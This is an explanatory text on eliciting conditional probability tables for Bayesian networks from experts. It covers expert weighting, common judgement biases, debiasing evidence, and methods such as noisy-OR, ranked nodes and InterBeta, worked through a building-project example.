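Suppose three experts have filled in row 5 of the building project, with delays divided into short and long, and have also answered calibration questions.

| | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight | On time | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Expert B | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
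| Expert C | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| Equal weights | | | | 0.550 | 0.267 | 0.183 |
| Performance weights | | | | 0.635 | 0.230 | 0.135 |

With equal weights, the probability of finishing on time is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.55. With performance weights, it is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.635. The probability of any delay falls from 0.45 to 0.365, mainly because the pessimistic expert C counts for less. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but they missed the true values too often. Both averaged rows sum to 1, as any weighted average of complete rows does if the weights sum to 1.

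This calculation is simplified. The full Classical Model averages each expert's whole range of uncertainty about a quantity, so the result can differ from an average of the best estimates.

In 26 of 33 professional studies since 2006, performance weights scored better than both equal weights and another averaging rule. That comparison favoured them because it used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the results, but they also did better when tested on questions that were not used to set the weights. But they require suitable calibration questions, which are hard to find for rare events or new kinds of project.

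An average can also hide disagreement. In one scenario from a study of household food security, five experts' estimates of the share of households in the most secure category ranged from 20% to 85%. Barons and colleagues list a combined estimate of 42% when the experts are weighted equally and 35% when they are weighted by performance. Either figure can go into the table, but a modeller who keeps only that figure loses the record of how widely the experts disagreed.

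### Two tables built by panels

That study used the IDEA protocol to model food security in the Australian state of Victoria. The child variable had four categories, from high to very low food security, and its parents were physical access to food, food availability and household income. The first two parents had two states each and income had three, so the table had 12 rows and 48 entries. The experts imagined 100 families in each situation and estimated how many would fall into each category. They could have estimated only three categories per row, 36 in total, and left the fourth to be found by subtraction. The researchers asked for all 48 because best estimates given separately need not sum to 100, and they rescaled each row afterwards.

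Each of the five experts also gave a lower and an upper bound for every entry, so each had to supply 144 numbers for the table and answer 20 calibration questions. The work took two days, including an online discussion after the workshop. The researchers combined the answers using performance weights. According to Blomaard and colleagues, income had by far the strongest effect.

The other panel, ten experts on pollinators in the UK, judged how likely honey bees, wild bees and other pollinating insects were to be abundant, depending on the weather, the environment and disease. Evidence about disease was scarce for everything except honey bees, so the researchers left disease out of the other two tables. The honey bee table therefore had eight rows, and the other two had four each. The experts estimated one probability per row, or 16 in all, and subtracting each from 1 gave the other 16 of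 the 32 values.

This also took two days. The researchers had planned to give the parents more than two states but cut the number to two so that the experts could finish in time. If all three parents of honey bee abundance had had three states, that table alone would have had 27 rows instead of eight. As a result of the simplification, the model treats every kind of unusual weather alike. The calibration exercise showed no significant differences between the experts, so the researchers weighted them equally.

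At the food security panel's pace of 48 values in two days, the 900 probabilities in the cancer network would take more than 37 days. The panel did much more work on each number, with two rounds of estimates, bounds and a check on the experts. A modeller with a large network rarely has time to do that for every row. Barons and colleagues used both panels' answers to test methods that rebuild a table from only a few of those answers.

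## What errors do experts make, and which safeguards help?

Averaging several experts' answers cancels some of their individual errors, but not the errors they share. Many shared errors are biases, which Staël von Holstein and Matheson define as discrepancies between a person's answers and what that person knows. Motivational biases come from what the person stands to gain by an answer, and cognitive biases come from how the person recalls and weighs information.

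To see what each bias does to a table, suppose an expert has given these probabilities of finishing late for the building project.

| Row | Troubles | How often the combination arises | Late | In this row and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.504 | 0.10 | 0.0504 |
| 2 | weather | 0.056 | 0.30 | 0.0168 |
| 3 | contractor | 0.126 | 0.25 | 0.0315 |
| 4 | contractor, weather | 0.014 | 0.50 | 0.0070 |
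| 5 | permit | 0.216 | 0.40 | 0.0864 |
| 6 | permit, weather | 0.024 | 0.60 | 0.0144 |
| 7 | permit, contractor | 0.054 | 0.65 | 0.0351 |
| 8 | all three | 0.006 | 0.85 | 0.0051 |
| All | | 1.000 | | 0.2467 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It sums to about 25%, which is the overall rate of late projects that the answers imply.

### What biases do to the rows

People who are unsure of a number often start from one they already have in mind and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. When there are only two outcomes, the natural starting point is fifty-fifty, so the rows an expert knows least about tend to be too close to 0.5. The previous answer can also act as an anchor. After saying 0.40 for row 5, the expert might move only to 0.45 for row 6, and the table would understate the effect of severe weather. The cancer physicians ran a similar risk when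 they described one row as "10% worse" than another, because any error in the first row carried over to the second.

Availability is the tendency to judge an event more probable the easier it is to recall or imagine. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that experts give too much weight to recent and dramatic events, and to a single report that reaches them through several channels. Rows for rare combinations are especially vulnerable because the expert may remember only one example. If the only project they remember with all three troubles ended in a famous lawsuit, they will probably give row 8 a number near 1.

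Renooij illustrates base-rate neglect with an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. People read a description of a man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description held no clue to his profession, so the probability that he was an engineer was 30%, but the median answer was 50%. Experts make the same mistake when they judge a row only on its details and forget how often comparable projects finish late. They then set the probability of finishing late too high in rows that sound bad and too low in rows that sound good. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend first asking for the rate among similar projects, and then asking how far the details justify moving away from it.

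Even in row 1, which sounds best because none of the three named troubles has occurred, a supplier can fail, the client can change the plans, or the workers can strike. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will happen. Fischhoff showed people 12 spinners with black sectors covering between 0.2% and 84% of the disk. On average, they gave a probability of 0.67 that at least one arrow would stop on black, although their own estimates for the separate spinners implied 0.996. To counter this, Staël von Holstein and Matheson have the expert list everything that could go wrong.

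According to Renooij, overconfidence is a particular problem with probabilities close to 0 and 1, where it can also do the most damage. Suppose a project finishes late although it had no permit delay and an experienced contractor, and nobody has recorded the weather. Only rows 1 and 2 are possible, so the probability that the weather was severe is 0.0168 / (0.0504 + 0.0168), or 25%. If the expert had put 0.01 in row 1 instead of 0.10, that probability would be 77%. With a zero in row 1, it would be 100%, and severe weather would be the only explanation possible in the network.

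Experts' motives can bias every row of a table. A manager who wants a project approved may understate the risk in every row, while one whose bonus depends on beating the forecast may overstate it. Other experts hide their doubts because they think they ought to know the answer. Renooij suggests explaining that the interviewer wants an honest assessment rather than a promise. These distortions are hard to detect afterwards, because a table that understates the risk in every row can still be coherent and have its rows in a sensible order.

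### Reversed conditionals

When an arrow runs from a cause to a symptom, the table needs the probability of the symptom given the cause. Experts sometimes give the probability of the cause given the symptom instead. In the building project, severe weather is a cause and a late finish is the symptom. The expert's table implies the following for 1,000 projects:

| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
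| Severe weather | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| No severe weather | 204 | 696 | 900 |
| Total | 247 | 753 | 1,000 |

The probability of finishing late given severe weather is 43 / 100, or 43%. The probability of severe weather given a late finish is 43 / 247, or 17%. An expert who recalls how many late projects had severe weather will arrive at 17%. Entering 17% in place of 43% would make severe weather appear to reduce the chance of finishing late, because 23% of projects without it finish late.

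Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, gave 45 people problems that asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true and the probability that it was false, given the same data. The reversed probabilities predicted how people's answers would depart from Bayes's theorem, the rule for turning one conditional probability into the other, and how far the two answers would be from adding up to 1. Someone who reverses both questions about severe weather will say 17% for late and 8% (57 / 753) for on time. These add up to only 25%, so a very low sum can be a sign that the expert has reversed the question.

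### Numbers that contradict one another

The probabilities experts give for a row with three or more states tend to sum to more than 1. When evidence fits several possibilities, people can judge all of them too likely, as *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* explains. Dividing an event into parts has a similar effect. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, cite experiments in which students judged the probability of a terrorist attack. When the question separated attacks by Al Qaeda from attacks by others, the two answers added up to 2.4 times the probability students gave for an attack by anyone. For the same reason, splitting "late" into a short and a long delay can make a late finish seem more likely.

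If the probabilities in a row don't sum to 1, the modeller can rescale them by dividing each by their sum. Mandel and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of correction helps. They asked 50 British intelligence analysts for the probabilities that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, and gave them the size of each tribe and figures for 12 clues. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to sum to 1, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the mean absolute error by 61%. Both steps together produced this reduction, so it can't all be attributed to rescaling.

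Rescaling makes a row coherent and keeps the ratios between its numbers, but it doesn't identify which number was wrong. The reversed answers of 17% and 8% become 70% and 30%, which sum to 1, but 70% is about as far from the correct 43% as 17% was. Once the modeller discards the original answers, nobody can see the error.

Two rows can also contradict each other even if each sums to 1. If the expert gave 0.35 for row 5 and 0.30 for row 6, severe weather would lower the risk for a project with a permit delay. That could be true if, for example, the contract extends the deadline after a storm, so the interviewer should ask for a reason before changing either number. If the expert has no reason, one of the numbers is probably a mistake.

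Celeux, Corset and colleagues (2009), in *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions*, identify one source of such mistakes. When experts judge what happens in the absence of a cause, many give the overall rate, as if the absence made no difference. For instance, when asked for the rate of throat cancer in non-smokers, they tend to give the rate for everyone. An expert who believes 35% of all projects finish late might therefore enter 0.35 in row 1, which would make projects with no troubles look riskier than those with severe weather or an inexperienced contractor.

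The overall rate can also be used to check the tables against each other, because it depends on both the child's rows and the parents' probabilities. Celeux and colleagues, who were modelling wear in a coolant pump at French nuclear plants, asked experts for overall rates even where the network did not need them. In the building project, the tables imply that 25% of projects finish late. If the expert says 35%, then at least one of the child's rows, the parents' probabilities or the expert's overall estimate has to change.

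The expert cannot make up the difference by changing only row 8, the rarest row and the one they are least sure of, because its probability would have to be about 18. Celeux and colleagues give a similar example, in which the repaired probability is an impossible 6.85. They advise changing common rows whose probabilities differ clearly from the overall rate. Row 1 fits that description, but its probability would have to rise to about 0.305, above those of rows 2 and 3. The expert would have to raise several rows together or reconsider how common the troubles are.

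The expert's overall rate may be wrong, since late projects are easier to remember. The firm can check it against its archive of 100 projects, which is too small to estimate most of the rows but large enough to estimate the overall rate. If the archive is representative, about 25 late projects would support the rows, and about 35 would support the expert's overall rate.

### Letting the network multiply

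Fischhoff's main experiment suggests that experts should judge one event at a time. He gave 210 people, mostly from a university community, 12 sets of three independent events and asked for the probability that all three would happen. Three groups saw spinners and judged the chance that every arrow would stop on black. A fourth group received the probabilities as percentages.

The probability that three events all happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. Only 22.3% of the participants respected this limit in all 12 sets, even though Fischhoff allowed a small margin for misjudging the spinners. Their average answer was 0.34 when each of the three spinners was half black, and 0.08 when each was one-eighth black. The correct answers were 0.125 and 0.002.

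The same people were far more accurate with single spinners, estimating about 0.49 for one that was half black and about 0.12 for one that was one-eighth black. They overestimated a 0.2% sector, putting it at between 0.7% and 1%. But misjudging the sectors can't explain the main result, because the group that received percentages did no better. In that group, 44% broke the rule in at least ten of the 12 sets.

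The firm should therefore ask for the probability of each trouble and the probability of finishing late in row 5, and let the software multiply them. It should avoid asking how likely a project is to have a permit delay, an experienced contractor and good weather and also finish late. Fischhoff advises against presenting a rare event to the public as a chain of likelier ones. This doesn't conflict with breaking a rare event into steps during elicitation, because the public would have to combine the steps in their heads, while the firm's software does that for the experts.

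The experiment supports this division of labour more strongly than it supports the rows, because a spinner shows its probability, whereas an expert has to work out how three troubles would act together in row 8. Errors in separate answers also multiply, so if three probabilities are each 10% too high, their product is 33% too high.

### Correcting a draft

A modeller can save the experts time by drafting the numbers and asking them to correct the result. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues did this in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), for robots that assess injured people after a disaster. They had no suitable public data, so they interviewed three experts, each with more than ten years' experience in emergency medicine. The experts said, for example, that a leg amputation almost always causes severe bleeding. The engineers turned such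 statements into probabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 for strong causal links, 0.4 to 0.6 for moderate ones, and close to the baseline for weak ones. The experts then looked for gaps and challenged the model's assumptions, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand.

A draft number can anchor an expert's judgement, so an expert who would have said 0.55 may accept 0.7 as reasonable. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn interviewers not to supply numbers for this reason. In the triage network, the probability that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes is 0.7, which falls between the engineers' bands for moderate and strong links. The experts accepted the model, but that doesn't show they would have chosen 0.7 themselves.

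In field tests with 20 casualties, adding the network raised the share of findings the system got right from 14% to 53%. Most of the gain came from filling in findings that the robots' sensors had missed. With the network, the system attempted 171 of the 180 findings instead of 55, and the share of attempts that were correct rose from 46% to 56%. The network was useful, but the test didn't compare the drafted tables with ones the experts had filled in from scratch.

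A modeller who wants to use a draft table can first ask the experts to fill in a sample of rows themselves. If their answers differ greatly from the draft, the experts should fill in the other important rows before seeing it.

### How well the safeguards work

Evidence on the safeguards is uneven, and little of it comes from experts filling in conditional probability tables. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* notes that evidence about debiasing tools in general is limited. A structured procedure is not enough by itself. In Mandel and colleagues' study, half of the analysts had just learned a standard intelligence method for comparing each piece of evidence with each hypothesis, and they were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the others.

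Training with feedback has some of the best evidence of any safeguard, but its effects depend on the task. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. When the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, the ranges contained the true value too rarely before the course, but the analysts were much better calibrated afterwards. When they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger, they were underconfident before the course and even more underconfident afterwards.

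Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. The study had no untrained comparison group, but the opposite results on the two tasks support their interpretation. Filling in a table row is more like the true-or-false task, because the expert gives a probability for a stated event. A course that warns only against overconfidence could therefore push a cautious expert's probabilities even closer to 0.5.

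*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a more encouraging result from a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly improved their calibration and accuracy. Football forecasters soon learn the results, but the building expert may never see enough projects in row 8 to learn from them. Practice questions therefore have to come from more common events.

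Renooij recommends asking for the probability of an event and of its complement, such as finishing late and finishing on time. Mandel and colleagues cite some studies in which the two answers add up to about 1 and others, including one with intelligence analysts, in which they add up to less. The second question can therefore expose an error, but only if the expert considers it separately. If it comes straight after the first, the expert can just subtract the first answer from 1.

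To counter availability and anchoring, Staël von Holstein and Matheson have the expert imagine that the opposite outcome has occurred and explain how it came about. For row 8, the expert would explain how a project with all three troubles could still finish on time. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which training people to look for reasons they might be wrong improved calibration, but note that similar prompts during elicitation have had little support. Their own course included this exercise, but their results don't show its separate effect. The exercise can backfire because a vivid story makes its ending seem more likely, so the interviewer should ask for a story about each outcome.

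Wording questions as frequencies helps with some errors. Renooij describes a well-known problem in which people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When asked how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description, most people correctly give the smaller number for feminist bank tellers. But reversing a conditional is still hard with frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss report that only 24% of people solve such problems in frequency form (in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019). Frequencies are also hard to use for rows so rare that the expert can't picture 100 cases, as the cancer physicians found.

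Showing related rows side by side makes it easy to see when their probabilities are in the wrong order. Renooij reports that when the decision researcher Ward Edwards had an expert consider the relationships between rows during elicitation, the expert gave similar probabilities when asked again. This evidence comes from only one expert, and consistent answers can still be wrong. An expert who sees the rows together may also anchor on the answer for the previous row. The interviewer can reduce this risk by asking about a few very different rows separately before showing the whole table.

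Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is. If the expert says 0.40 for row 5 one week and 0.60 the next, the firm knows not to rely on even the first decimal place. Two identical answers are weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the expert may remember the first answer or repeat a mistake. Renooij considers it infeasible to repeat every question for a large network, so the modeller has to choose a few rows.

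## How can a few expert judgements fill a whole table?

A modeller who can carefully elicit only a few rows from an expert can use a formula to calculate the others. Each formula assumes something about how the parents jointly affect the child, so the table can be wrong even if all the expert's answers are right.

### Noisy-OR: one number per cause

The best-known formula, noisy-OR, suits a yes/no child whose parents are causes that are either present or absent. The expert gives each cause a strength, the probability that it would produce the effect by itself. The expert also gives a leak, the probability that something outside the model would produce the effect. Suppose the building expert gives a leak of 0.10 and strengths of 0.40 for a permit delay, 0.20 for an inexperienced contractor and 0.30 for severe weather.

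The formula treats the leak and each trouble that is present as separate chances of making the project late. The project finishes on time only if none of them delays it. If they work independently, the probability that none does is a product:

P(on time) = (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of each trouble that is present)

| Row | Troubles | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 2 | weather | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.37 |
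| 3 | contractor | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 4 | contractor, weather | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 5 | permit | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 6 | permit, weather | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 7 | permit, contractor | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 8 | all three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.70 |

Four answers fill eight rows here. With ten causes, 11 answers would fill 1,024 rows.

The strength of a permit delay is 0.40, but the probability in row 5 is 0.46 because the leak also applies. An interviewer can ask how likely a project is to finish late if a permit delay is its only listed trouble. The expert should say 0.46, and the modeller then removes the leak by calculating 1 − 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.40. Alternatively, the interviewer can ask how likely the permit delay is to make the project late if nothing else goes wrong, listed or not, which gives 0.40 directly. A modeller who confuses the two questions counts the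 leak twice or not at all.

An experiment published in 2004 compared both questions with filling in the table directly. People gave more accurate numbers when they answered noisy-OR questions, and the question that excludes the leak seemed to work better. However, the relationship they had to describe followed the noisy-OR rule. The experiment therefore supports asking about one cause at a time where the rule holds, but it can't show how often the rule holds.

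### When causes don't act separately

In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) state the assumption that each parent affects the child through its own mechanism, and that these mechanisms operate independently once the parents' states are known. The parents themselves need not be independent. If inexperienced contractors cause more permit delays, the firm can draw an arrow between those two variables and still use noisy-OR for the delay that both can cause.

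The assumption fails if one trouble makes another worse. For example, an experienced contractor may respond to a permit delay by bringing forward work that doesn't need the permit, while an inexperienced one just waits. The expert in the discussion of biases, who filled in all eight rows directly, seems to have had something like this in mind. That expert gave probabilities of 0.10 for no troubles, 0.40 for a permit delay alone and 0.25 for an inexperienced contractor alone. Given those answers, noisy-OR would give 0.50 for both troubles together, but the expert said 0.65. For all three troubles, noisy-OR would give 0.61, but the expert said 0.85.

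Causes can also overlap. Storms do little harm to a site that is already closed for lack of a permit, so noisy-OR would overestimate the combined risk. Drury and colleagues give the example of honey bees, which may forage less in heavy rain or strong wind. If each had a strength of 0.5, noisy-OR would put the probability of less foraging at 0.75 when both occur, even with no leak. If rain and wind keep the bees in by the same mechanism, the second may add nothing, and the probability should then stay at 0.5.

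Noisy-OR also cannot represent a parent that lowers the risk, because adding a cause never reduces the probability of the effect. For example, severe weather lowers the risk under a contract that extends the deadline after a storm.

Drury and colleagues propose grouping causes that interact and assuming independence only between groups. In their version of noisy-OR, the causes in a group share one mechanism and one strength, so six causes in three groups need three numbers instead of six. To keep the interaction the expert described, the building firm could group the permit delay with the contractor and fill in a small table for that pair, leaving severe weather as a separate cause.

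### Noisy-MAX and how often it fits

Noisy-MAX extends the rule to effects with ordered states. Each cause separately produces some level of the effect, and the child takes the highest level that any of them produces. Suppose the firm distinguishes short from long delays, and the expert judges what each source of delay would do by itself:

| | No delay | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background (leak) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
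| Permit delay | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Severe weather | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

When both troubles are present, the project is on time with probability 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.378. It avoids a long delay only if none of the three sources causes one, which has probability 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.791. The row is therefore 0.378 for on time, 0.413 for a short delay and 0.209 for a long one. Under this rule, two short delays never add up to a long one, which is a doubtful assumption for a building site.

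One way to judge the rule is to count the tables it can reproduce in existing networks. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which noisy-MAX fitted as many as half of the tables well in two of three networks. That is a high share for such a simple rule, but at least half of the tables in those two networks need something else. Blomaard and colleagues also cite a network for the early detection of classical swine fever in pigs, whose researchers cautiously concluded that noisy-OR with a leak was suitable for diagnosis. It cut the number of parameters from 470 to 348, a saving of only about a quarter, which is far less than the formula would suggest for a single table with many parents.

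### The weighted sum algorithm

Noisy-OR treats "absent" as a neutral state, which doesn't work for a variable such as staff morale, where every level matters. In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, Das designed the weighted sum algorithm for parents like this, which an expert thinks about together. For example, an expert knows from experience how morale, training and management go together in a company. Das contrasts such parents with Pearl's example of a burglar alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. Noisy-OR suits the alarm because an expert can judge burglaries without knowing about earthquakes.

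Such an expert struggles to imagine a company with very high morale, very poor training and very poor management. The algorithm avoids asking about it. For each state of each parent, the expert decides which states of the other parents most likely accompany it, and gives the child's probabilities for that combination. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights sum to 1. To fill in any other row, the modeller looks up the answer for each parent's state and takes the weighted average:

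row = w1 × (answer for parent 1's state) + … + wn × (answer for parent n's state)

In the company example, three parents with five levels each give 125 rows. The expert has to judge at most 15 of them, and only five if the three parents are usually at the same level, such as low morale with low training and low managerial skill.

Das calculates the row that was hard to imagine. If morale has half the weight and the other two parents have a quarter each, the chance of very low efficiency is 40%, very high efficiency is also 40%, and average efficiency is 3%. Das thinks these two peaks represent a confusing case fairly. But an expert who thinks that good and bad influences cancel out would expect average efficiency to be most likely, and the weighted sum can't produce that from these answers.

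An average also can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it. This makes the algorithm a poor choice for the building project, where each trouble is rare and so usually occurs without the others. The expert would be asked about rows 5, 3 and 2 and give 0.40, 0.25 and 0.30. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of finishing late in row 8 is

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.335

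so a project with all three troubles would look safer than one with only a permit delay.

Das could not test the algorithm against correct tables, because they rarely exist. The justification is that a weighted average resembles how experts adjust from familiar cases. This resemblance is a reason to expect experts to accept the results, but it is weaker evidence that the results are accurate, because people often adjust too little from a familiar starting point.

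### Ranked nodes

The ranked nodes method places the ordered states of every variable on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the firm grades the project's delay and each of its three troubles as serious, moderate or minor. "Serious" covers the bottom third of the scale, "moderate" the middle third and "minor" the top third. The full table has 27 rows, one for each combination of the three troubles' grades.

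The expert, usually with a modeller's help, chooses a weight for each parent, a function for combining the parents, and a variance that sets how uncertain the child remains. As Perkusich and colleagues describe it, the function turns the parents' positions into a central value for the child. The method then centres a bell curve on that value, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and takes the area over each state's interval as that state's probability.

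For example, a project might have a minor permit delay, a moderately inexperienced contractor and serious weather. The midpoints of these states' intervals are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and their equally weighted mean is 0.5. If the variance is 0.04, the probabilities in this row are about 0.20 for a minor delay, 0.60 for a moderate one and 0.20 for a serious one. The full method also lets each parent vary within its interval, which spreads the probabilities slightly further.

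If one serious problem is enough to cause a serious delay, the modeller can replace the mean with a weighted minimum, which pulls the central value towards the parent in the worst state. The modeller can also use a weighted maximum to pull it towards the parent in the best state.

The curve has a single peak, so the method can't represent a project that will probably either go smoothly or fail badly. In the usual set-up, the same variance also applies to every row, so an expert can't express confidence about projects with no serious troubles and great uncertainty about the worst ones. The states must have a natural order too, which rules out parents such as the type of building.

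People seldom have a variance in mind, so experts usually find the settings by trial and error. Barons and colleagues point out that someone who can tell whether the resulting table looks right must already have an idea of what it should contain. An automated version avoids this problem. The expert fills in some complete rows (eight for the 27-row table), and a computer searches for the settings that best reproduce them.

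### Functional interpolation and InterBeta

In functional interpolation, the expert fills in the corners of the table, which are the rows where every parent is in its best or worst state. The modeller fits a normal curve to each of these rows, then interpolates between the curves' averages and spreads to get the curve for each intermediate row.

Because the expert judges the combinations of extreme states directly, the method can capture interactions between them. For example, the expert's answers can reflect that serious weather does far more harm to an inexperienced contractor's project. The method can miss a threshold between the extremes, as when weather does no harm until it is bad enough to stop the cranes. The number of extreme combinations doubles with each added parent, from eight with three parents to 1,024 with ten. If all the parents are yes/no variables, every row is an extreme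 combination, so the expert must judge the whole table.

The company Bayesian Intelligence developed InterBeta, which needs only two complete rows of the table, one with every parent in its best state and one with every parent in its worst. It represents each row as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The curve can be flat, lean towards either end, peak in the middle, or peak at both ends.

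Suppose the building expert's best row corresponds to Beta(4, 1) and the worst to Beta(1, 4). Cutting the scale into three equal intervals gives these probabilities:

| | Minor delay | Moderate | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best row, Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Worst row, Beta(1, 4) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Every other row has a weight between 0 (the worst row) and 1 (the best). In the simplest version, a parent contributes 1 in its best state, 0.5 in the middle and 0 in its worst, and the row's weight is the average. For the project with one minor, one moderate and one serious trouble, that is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The method then interpolates α and β:

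α = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

β = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

Beta(2.5, 2.5) gives about 0.23, 0.53 and 0.23, so a moderate delay is the most likely result. Averaging the two rows directly, as the weighted sum algorithm does, would have given about 0.41 at each end and 0.19 in the middle. Interpolating the shape of the curve avoids these two peaks.

If one trouble matters more than the others, the interviewer can ask which one, and how important each of the others is by comparison, for example "80% as important". With these weights for the parents, the expert gives nine numbers in total to fill the 81 entries of the 27-row table. The expert can add further detail where it matters by giving a weight to every state of each parent, or to every row.

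Unless the expert weights every row, InterBeta treats each parent's contribution as separate, so it can't represent a parent that reverses the effect of another. Even with row weights, every row has to lie on the line between the best and worst rows, so a special case with a completely different pattern doesn't fit.

InterBeta also depends heavily on the worst row, which is often the one the expert has seen least. Blomaard and colleagues propose a variant, ExtraBeta, in which experts choose two rows they know well, one fairly good and one fairly bad. Many pairs of rows worked about as well as the two extremes, as long as the rows were far enough apart. If one parent matters much more than the others, it should be in its best state in the good row and its worst state in the bad one.

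### Rebuilding finished tables

One way to compare the methods is to take a table that experts have filled in completely, use each method to rebuild it from fewer numbers, and measure the difference. Blomaard and colleagues did this with 34 tables, using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For the expert's row P and the rebuilt row Q, it is

KL = sum over the states of P × ln(P / Q)

Identical rows have a divergence of 0. For a yes/no variable, replacing a probability of 50% with 38% gives a divergence of 0.03, while 26% gives 0.13 and 15% gives 0.34. Blomaard and colleagues average the divergence over all the rows, so the average can be low even if a few rows are badly wrong.

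Their largest table comes from a network about the survival of polar bears and has 288 entries in 72 rows.

| Method | Numbers needed | Mean KL divergence | Rows with the same most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, state weights | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| InterBeta, row weights | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
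| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Ranked nodes, automated | 32 | 0.28 | 54% |
| Functional interpolation, best version | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

On this table, three weights cut InterBeta's error by more than 40%, while weights for each state reduced it little further. Asking the expert for more answers sometimes made the result worse. When the researchers added a third complete row, with every parent in a middle state, to the simplest version, the divergence rose from 0.23 to 1.03.

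Blomaard and colleagues conclude that InterBeta with parent weights is the best of the methods, but in their full results the ranking evidently depends on the table. Ranked nodes came closer than InterBeta with parent weights on nine of the 16 polar bear tables. On one of those nine, the divergence was 0.21 for ranked nodes and 0.36 for InterBeta. Functional interpolation with beta curves came closer than InterBeta on 13 of the 16, though it needs the expert to fill in many more rows. InterBeta did clearly better than ranked nodes on the food security tables.

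All these figures are best cases, because a computer searched for the weights and other settings that most closely reproduced the finished table. In a real elicitation there is no finished table, and an expert has to supply the weights from judgement. The comparison therefore shows what shapes of table each method can represent, but not how good a table an expert would produce with it.

Reproducing the experts' table is also a different goal from getting the probabilities right. Blomaard and colleagues suggest that a rebuilt table could even be more accurate than the original, because experts who answer fewer questions are less tired. That is plausible, but a comparison that treats the original as correct cannot test it.

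### The pollinator and food security tables

Barons and colleagues had earlier tested InterBeta on the tables from the pollinator and food security panels. They also fitted weights by computer, but the simplest version needs no weights and used the best and worst rows as the experts gave them, so it comes closest to a real partial elicitation.

In the food security table, the experts' average estimates of the share of households with high food security were 22% in one situation and 87% in another. The simplest version of InterBeta, which gives all parents equal weight, produced 46% for both because it couldn't account for the dominant effect of income. When Blomaard and colleagues later rebuilt the table of averaged estimates, adding parent weights cut the divergence from 0.18 to 0.03.

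The honey bee table was easier to approximate. With fitted parent weights, the divergence from the experts' average was only 0.003, but the method saved few judgements because the table has just eight rows. Cain's method, which is also common, asks the expert for the best and worst rows, plus one row for each change to a single parent. Its divergence was slightly lower, at 0.002, and it needed five of the eight rows.

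Barons and colleagues found little difference between averaging the experts' answers before completing the table and completing a table for each expert before averaging, so a panel can use whichever order is more convenient. They also found that InterBeta reproduced equally weighted and performance-weighted tables about equally well, and they suggest that panels using it could leave out the calibration questions. The finding doesn't justify this suggestion, because it doesn't show that the two tables are equally accurate, and calibration questions are meant to help find the more accurate one.

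### A comparison in a software company's meetings

In September 2026, Perkusich and colleagues published a comparison of the weighted sum algorithm with ranked nodes, using judgements that experts had given several years earlier for two networks at a Brazilian software laboratory. One network helps teams choose features for their next stage of work, and the other helps them choose screen designs. Both estimate whether an option's overall value is low, medium or high. Two people who knew the projects supplied the judgements for each network.

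The researchers compared the networks with the experts' expectations in 15 invented scenarios. The weighted sum networks gave the highest probability to the value the experts expected in all seven scenarios about features and six of the eight about designs. The ranked nodes networks did so in four of the seven and four of the eight.

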